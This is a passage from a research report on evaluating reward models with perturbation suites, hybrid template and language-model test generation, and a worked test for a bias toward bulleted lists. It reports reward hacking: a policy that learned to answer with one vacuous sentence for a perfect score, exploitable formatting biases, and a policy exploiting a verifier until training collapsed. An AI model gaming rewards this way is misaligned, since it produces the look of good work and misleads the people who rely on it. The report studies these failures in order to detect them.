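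| Insert a false assumption | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | Yes | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording barely changed the scores, and many corrupted solutions still scored high. Tiwari and colleagues infer that these reward models may detect fluent reasoning rather than correct reasoning.

It is harder to say which model misses which errors, because the paper's text and table disagree. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalises mismatched questions, with score changes clustering around −0.8, while Qwen largely misses them. In the table, Qwen penalises them more on average, and Skywork's average change of −0.20 doesn't fit a cluster at −0.8.

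The stability under rewording may be slightly overstated. GPT-4o checked all the cases, but people reviewed only those in which the score moved by more than 0.5, and the team discarded any of these that had confounding problems. For reworded solutions, this removed some large score changes but kept flawed cases with small ones. The standard deviations for rewording were 0.03 to 0.05, so the review probably removed few cases.

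The printed examples also show that a reward model can pass an invariance test while missing an error. In the example of added wordiness, both versions wrongly conclude from 8x = 12 that x = 3, so a reward model could give both a perfect score and pass. The example of a false assumption could instead fail a model for a reasonable score. It inserts "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" into a solution, and if no later step uses the assumption, a small penalty could be fair.

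Removing or replacing the question needs no language model and leaves the solution's text unchanged, so a generator's writing style can't explain those results. Qwen's average drop of 0.07 when the question is removed is therefore among the cleaner findings, although a model designed to find the first wrong step might reasonably accept steps that are internally consistent. Changing the numbers in the question makes the steps wrong, and both models did react to that.

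These results don't directly contradict reWordBench, where paraphrases lowered reward models' accuracy by 8 to 16 points in the table above. An average score change of 0.02 can still alter a close ranking, and there are fewer ways to reword a short algebra step than a chat response. Other harmless changes may affect process reward models more. *EST-PRM* tested five of these models on 4,687 chains of reasoning, changing the structure but keeping the final answer, and found that the models' scores stopped tracking correctness in clearly different ways.

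### Odd inputs and realistic ones

Odd-looking tests may use inputs that a reward model never meets in use. During RLHF it scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on substantially different texts can mislead. If the policy never wraps its answers in rows of quotation marks, the reward model never has to score such answers. This favours model rewrites, which read like chatbot prose, although the generator's prose may differ from the policy's. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* also objects that paraphrases don't reflect the complicated variation that reward models face in practice.

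But training changes what the policy writes. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy with the Qwen process reward model, it soon answered with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mathematical mistake, so it got a perfect score. The policy's outputs before training would have given a tester little reason to consider this a realistic response. Developers often penalise a policy for moving far from its starting point, which limits this drift but doesn't rule it out.

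We can narrow the disagreement by asking whether the policy could write the odd text and would gain by doing so. The ciphers and pasted answers in reWordBench change the prompt, which the policy doesn't write, so it can't exploit them, though they may still matter if users send strange prompts. A policy has no reason to add quotation marks that lower its score. A "good" comment after each line of code looks just as artificial, but a policy could easily learn to add one if it raised the score. reWordBench doesn't show whether it does, because the rule also labels the other program "bad". Adding only the "good" comments would test this. A policy could also exploit the bonus for triple spaces that Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found.

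### From suite results to trained policies

The best evidence for a test suite would be that its results predict what happens when a policy trains against the reward model. No study seems to have measured the ranking accuracy drops of many reward models and then trained a policy with each. The indirect evidence is mostly discouraging.

Malik and colleagues list benchmark scores for eight of their strongest reward models, all from the same lineage as the policy. The benchmarks include RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues' suite of style rewrites. The reward model with the lowest scores on both (65.9 on RM-Bench and 55.5 on RewardBench 2) produced the best policy, which averaged 60.7 on the policy's own tests. The one with the highest scores (69.1 and 68.5) produced a policy that averaged 59.8. All eight policies averaged between 59.5 and 60.7, so these differences may be noise, but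 a 13-point range on RewardBench 2 made no visible difference to the policies' averages.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's performance, and notes that reward models with similar accuracy can produce quite different policies.

Results for the Crome reward model are more encouraging, though it was used to select responses rather than to train a model. Its PairPM version, which compares two responses directly, beat the standard model on 21 of 23 transformations in the rebuilt reWordBench, and GPT-4 preferred the responses Crome selected more often than the standard model's. Crome won 28% of comparisons and lost 14% with 4 candidates per prompt, and won 45% and lost 22% with 32. The margin grew because there were fewer ties, not because the benefit increased with optimisation, since Crome won about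 67% of the decided comparisons in both cases. Crome was also more accurate on the original RewardBench, so we can't attribute the wins to robustness alone.

A good score on a fixed test can also be misleading. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) studied verifiers, models that check whether a mathematical answer is correct. One did well on fixed tests, but during reinforcement learning the policy learned to exploit it. Accuracy fell, and training eventually collapsed.

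Tiwari and colleagues most directly connect a perturbation to an optimised policy. They trained a policy with a smaller Skywork process reward model, then reworded its solutions to new problems. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain, which they attribute to style. On ordinary solutions, rewording had lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02, about an eighth as much. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in size, but it suggests that stability on ordinary solutions is a poor guide to stability on the texts a policy produces after training. The rest of the gain survived rewording but didn't reflect good mathematics either, since accuracy on the training problems never exceeded about 4%.

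How a suite combines its results may also matter. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that accuracy predicted people's preference for the trained model better than the other measures it tried. Scores from the lower end of a reward model's results generally predicted that preference better than averages did, which makes sense if a policy exploits the reward model's weakest area. A suite that reports only its average drop could therefore hide the recipe that matters most.

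## Suites that combine templates with language models

reWordBench runs rules and model-written paraphrases side by side, but each of its changed texts comes from one or the other. A suite can also split the work on a single test case. A person can write a frame and let a language model fill the gaps, or a language model can write a script that then makes every change. Researchers built most of these combinations to test other systems, such as sentiment classifiers, chat models and Java programs, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well the combinations would work for reward models.

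### Human frames with gaps for a model to fill

CheckList uses a language model to suggest words for its templates. The tester leaves a blank in a sentence, such as "I really {mask} the flight.", and RoBERTa, a model trained to guess missing words, suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The tester sorts these into positive, negative and neutral lists, which other tests can reuse. Ribeiro and colleagues also combined RoBERTa's guesses with WordNet, a database of word meanings, so that a perturbation uses only synonyms that fit the sentence.

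Newer models can fill much larger gaps. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tests 20 language models for 30 biases known from research on human decisions. Each bias has a control template and a treatment template that differ only in the part meant to trigger the bias. In the anchoring test, both templates describe a manager who has a resource to allocate and ask what percentage to use. The treatment template first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than, say, 87%. A model shows the bias if it then picks a higher percentage than it did in the control.

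GPT-4o writes the manager's job, the organisation and the task, and a small program picks the number. When the same gap appears in both templates, GPT-4o fills it once and the software copies the text into the other template. This copying is the most useful part for testing reward models, because polish from the generator that is identical in both versions can't explain a difference between their scores unless it interacts with the treatment. For example, a language model could write a long answer once, and a script could add "I'm not entirely sure, but" to one copy.

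The dataset has 30,000 tests, five for each combination of a bias and one of 200 management scenarios. Malberg and colleagues read all the scenarios. Three industries had an implausible one, so they regenerated the scenarios for those industries. They also read 300 finished tests and found three with flaws that could affect the result. For seven biases, a program checked whether GPT-4o had followed the instructions that code can verify, such as a ban on numbers. GPT-4o always followed them for four of these biases and did so between 96.7% and 99.6% of the time for the other three.

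These figures are much better than the roughly 40% of invalid cases that Ludwick and Hsiao found in both SANE and JRH, although the tasks and checks were different. A lower error rate makes sense here because the human-written frame carries out the recipe and GPT-4o only supplies the setting. But ten tests per bias are too few to show that any one template is reliable. If a template produced an invalid test one time in ten, a sample of ten would still contain no invalid tests 35% of the time.

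Filling gaps this way makes a suite easier to scale and keeps most of a template's control. It also produces more realistic text than word lists do. Coverage improves much less, because a person still has to write the part that differs between versions, and nobody can write a passage in advance that would make every answer warmer.

### Turning a model's hard cases into templates

In *SYNTHEVAL*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024) looked for weaknesses in sentiment and toxicity classifiers by generating sentences with a language model, then having people write templates based on them. For each task, Llama 2 7B wrote 100,000 sentences, prompted with five words at a time from an existing dataset, and then classified them. Software selected the 10,000 sentences on which Llama's probabilities differed most from the classifier's. People looked through these for common phrases and repeated mistakes,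 then wrote 12 templates for sentiment and eight for toxicity from the patterns they found.

One template is "I thought this {NOUN} was {NEG ADJ}." followed by a revision such as "I was wrong." A RoBERTa classifier with 92.4% accuracy on a standard benchmark got only 10% of these examples right. A template lets the tester change one part at a time. In the matching template with a positive adjective, moving the revision from the end to the beginning lowered the accuracy of a smaller classifier, DistilBERT, from 45% to 6%.

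Llama sometimes added random characters to the end of a sentence by mistake, which gave Zhao and colleagues the idea for a test that does so deliberately. The toxicity classifiers DistilBERT and RoBERTa were both less than 6% accurate with 60 to 70 nonsense characters added. With ten, DistilBERT was 84% accurate and RoBERTa 100%, so reporting only the longer strings would have made the classifiers look far more fragile.

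This approach improves coverage, since people find failures they might not have thought of, and the final templates are easy to control and run at scale. But people lose some of that coverage when they write the templates. Zhao and colleagues couldn't find templates for irony and similes, for example, although both also confused the classifiers. The tests also become less realistic, because a varied set of sentences turns into hundreds of short ones about books and films.

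The method also depends on the model used for comparison. Llama's accuracy on the sentiment benchmark was 93.0%, barely higher than RoBERTa's, so a disagreement between them doesn't show which is wrong. If both make the same mistake, no human reads the sentence. A tester could adapt the method by collecting response pairs that a reward model and a trusted judge rank differently. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy used a similar contrast to find the bias toward triple spaces, which a one-line script can now test.

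### A model proposes and a person selects

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, in which a language model proposes tests and the user checks them, organises them and steers the model toward better ones. Ribeiro and Lundberg report that, in experiments on eight tasks, AdaTest made users five to ten times more effective at finding bugs than existing approaches did.

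*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes a later version, AdaTest++, and shows a user auditing a sentiment classifier. The user has made a topic called "Sanitation work" inside a larger one called "Profession". The classifier fails four of the topic's six tests by treating sanitation jobs as negative. AdaTest++ also lets the user answer "Not sure" when judging an output. Testers of reward models would probably need that option often, because many preferences are open to dispute.

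This approach improves coverage, and a person sees every test before it enters the suite. How much people can read limits the size of the suite, and two users may steer the model toward quite different topics.

The four failures out of six don't give a failure rate, because the search is designed to move toward tests the classifier fails. This matters even more when comparing reward models. A suite built by searching for model A's failures will tend to make model B look better, even if the two are equally reliable. For a fair comparison, testers could generate new cases on the same topics and keep every valid one, whether or not either model fails it.

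Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs* (2022) points out that the tests are effectively labelled data, so developers can also train on them to fix the bugs they reveal. Developers then need new tests to check whether the fix works beyond the training examples.

### A model writes the rule

Some changes are easy to describe but tedious to program. *MR-Adopt* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write the program. It starts with tests of Java software in which a developer typed in two related inputs, such as 1 January and 2 January 2024, without writing a function that turns one into the other. MR-Adopt generates that function (here, "add one day"), so the same test can run on any date.

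The language model first generates more pairs of inputs with the same relation. Some pairs are wrong, such as 1 January 2024 with 1 January 2025, so the software runs each pair through the developer's test and discards those that fail. The language model then writes five candidate functions from the remaining examples. The software removes code that doesn't affect the result, tries each candidate on new inputs and keeps the one that works most often.

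With GPT-3.5, 72 of 100 functions worked on every input prepared for the evaluation, compared with 54 when GPT-3.5 wrote them without the extra steps. The functions produced valid changed inputs for 91% of 1,366 originals. When language models changed each input directly, 44% to 53% of the results were valid.

That gap may be smaller with newer models. The experiment used GPT-3.5 and two small open models, while Zheng and colleagues describe a more recent workflow in which reasoning models got over 99% of the changed inputs right. A script is still cheaper, since the tester pays for the language model once and then runs the code on any number of texts. But scripts can fail on unusual inputs. One generated function, meant to produce a higher version number, handled versions like "1.0.1" but failed on "1.0-A1".

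For reward models, a language model could write a script that removes Markdown, with exceptions for code and mathematics. Xu and colleagues could use the developers' tests to reject bad functions, but preference pairs don't come with such tests. A tester can sometimes write one, such as a check that the words and their order stay the same after the script removes the Markdown. Scripts from other people also need checking. Zheng and colleagues cite a study of defect-detection tools in which many published code transformations changed the meaning of programs, although they were supposed to preserve it.

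This combination adds scale and control, but it does not make a rule's output more realistic, and it covers only changes that code can make.

### How common these combinations are

Zheng and colleagues reviewed 93 studies in their 2026 survey of metamorphic testing and language models. Seventy tested language models or systems built on them, and 34 used language models to help with the testing, so at least 11 did both. The survey groups the 34 by stage of testing, not by how people and models divide the work, so we can't tell from it which of the four combinations is most common.

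One approach is to use code for exact changes and a language model for changes that depend on meaning, as Cho and colleagues did.

People often remain involved because language models propose bad expected relations. In one early study that the survey covers, many of ChatGPT's suggestions were vague, unjustifiable or wrong. Later work on a nuclear-style thermal-hydraulic safety program did better with a more detailed prompt and expert feedback, and the language model found all 44 relations the experts had identified and 24 more. Zheng and colleagues warn that automation may replace the work of writing tests with the work of checking which are valid.

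The survey has no category for reward models. Among the suites already described, FBI and JRH combine human recipes with model-written cases, but they test language-model judges.

### A worked design for bulleted lists

The following design tests whether a reward model favours bulleted lists. It is original to this report, and its sample sizes are illustrative. The question suits a combined test because both a script and a language model can turn prose into a list.

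The tester starts with 600 chatbot answers in plain prose. Half answer prompts that suit a list, such as requests for instructions, and half answer prompts that don't, such as requests for comfort. The topics should also vary, since the effect of triple spaces changed direction from one topic to another. Li, Singh and colleagues (2024) suggest a way to do this in *Automatic Generation of Behavioral Test Cases For Natural Language Processing*. They used software to sort product reviews into topics, then picked ten from each while avoiding near duplicates.

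Each answer then gets several new versions:

| Version | How to make it |
|---|---|
| Rule list | A script puts each sentence on a new line after a bullet |
| Line breaks only | The script does the same without the bullets |
| List rewrite | A generator turns the original into a bulleted list with the same content |
| Prose again | The same generator turns its list back into prose |
| Placebo | The generator writes out the original again with the same content and layout |

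Two generators from different model families write the last three versions, for a total of 3,600 rewrites. At the price Reber and colleagues paid, these would cost less than $5, though long answers would cost more. Including the original, the reward model scores nine versions of each answer.

Two differences in score provide the main results:

$$\text{rule effect} = r(\text{rule list}) - r(\text{original})$$

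$$\text{double-rewrite effect} = r(\text{list rewrite}) - r(\text{prose again})$$

The tester should decide beforehand how large an effect matters. A reasonable threshold is 0.2 points, which would move an even Bradley-Terry comparison from 50% to 55%. If the differences for individual answers have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average over 600 answers has a 95% margin of error of about 0.08. A method shows a preference for lists if the whole 95% interval is above 0.2, and no meaningful preference if the interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2. An interval entirely below −0.2 means the reward model penalises lists. If the interval crosses either threshold, the tester needs more answers.

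| Rule shows a preference? | Double rewrite shows a preference? | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The reward model favours bulleted lists | Whether people prefer them too |
| No | Yes | Generator style: the lists contain something besides bullets | Headings, bold labels and length |
| Yes | No | The rule's text is unnatural, or a rewrite failed | The version with only line breaks, and whether "prose again" is still a list |
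| No | No | The reward model has no preference of this size on these prompts | The two kinds of prompt separately, since opposite effects could cancel |

Suppose that only the double rewrite shows a preference, with these invented average scores for one generator:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 |
| Rule list | 1.05 |
| Placebo | 1.40 |
| List rewrite | 1.90 |
| Prose again | 1.45 |

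Comparing the list rewrite with the original gives an effect of 0.90. Judging by the placebo, about 0.40 of this comes from the generator's general polish. The double rewrite leaves an effect of 0.45, but the rule effect is only 0.05. The generator may be adding a bold label to every bullet and removing the labels when it turns the list back into prose, in which case the double rewrite doesn't cancel their effect.

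A script can test this by deleting the labels from the list rewrites. If their average score falls to 1.50, the remaining effect is 0.05, the same as the rule's. If the score hardly changes, the rule may be the problem, because lists of full sentences that begin with "However" or "This" are awkward, and the awkwardness could cancel a real preference for bullets.

Before relying on the placebo, the tester should count the changed words to make sure that the generator didn't just copy the original.

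For the human check, readers first compare 50 rule lists and 50 list rewrites from each generator with the originals. They mark any changed facts and any lists that don't look like something a chatbot would write. Three people then vote on 100 pairs, each consisting of a list rewrite and its "prose again" version. At $1 a vote, the voting costs $300.

Suppose the reward model chooses the list in 75% of those pairs. That would be strong evidence of bias if people chose it in 40%, but weak evidence if they chose it in 70%. A human figure close to the model's is quite possible, since people liked structured answers about as much as the reward models did in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. The margin of error on the human figure is about 10 points overall and about 14 for each kind of prompt, so this check would detect only large differences.

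### What to report

Zheng and colleagues complain that studies don't consistently record even the model version, the prompt template or the number of runs. For a suite that combines rules and rewrites, other researchers would need at least the following to check the results:

| What to report | How it helps |
|---|---|
| Each generator's exact version, settings and dates of use | A model can change while its name stays the same |
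| Full instructions for the generator and any model that checks its work | Small changes in wording can alter the rewrites |
| Code and random seeds for the rules | Others can reproduce the edits and look for bugs |
| All original and changed texts | Others can score the same cases without the generator |
| Share of valid cases for each recipe, who checked them and how many they read | A good average can hide a broken recipe |
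| Number of discarded cases and the reasons | Filters can make a suite easier or harder |
| Results for each recipe and each generator | Readers can see whether an effect depends on one generator |
| Whether a reward model's failures influenced which cases were kept | A suite built around one model's failures is unfair to that model |

The builders should also report the share of failures that are genuine, since readers need both shares to correct the failure rate. If a language model did the checking, the builders should name the model and report how often people agreed with it.

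If a suite's builders publish every text, the tests may end up in the training data of later reward models. Zheng and colleagues recommend generating new cases from abstract descriptions and refreshing benchmarks regularly. The builders could also publish one set of texts so that others can check their work, and keep a second set from the same recipes private. If a new reward model does much better on the public set than on the private one, it may have been trained on the published tests.
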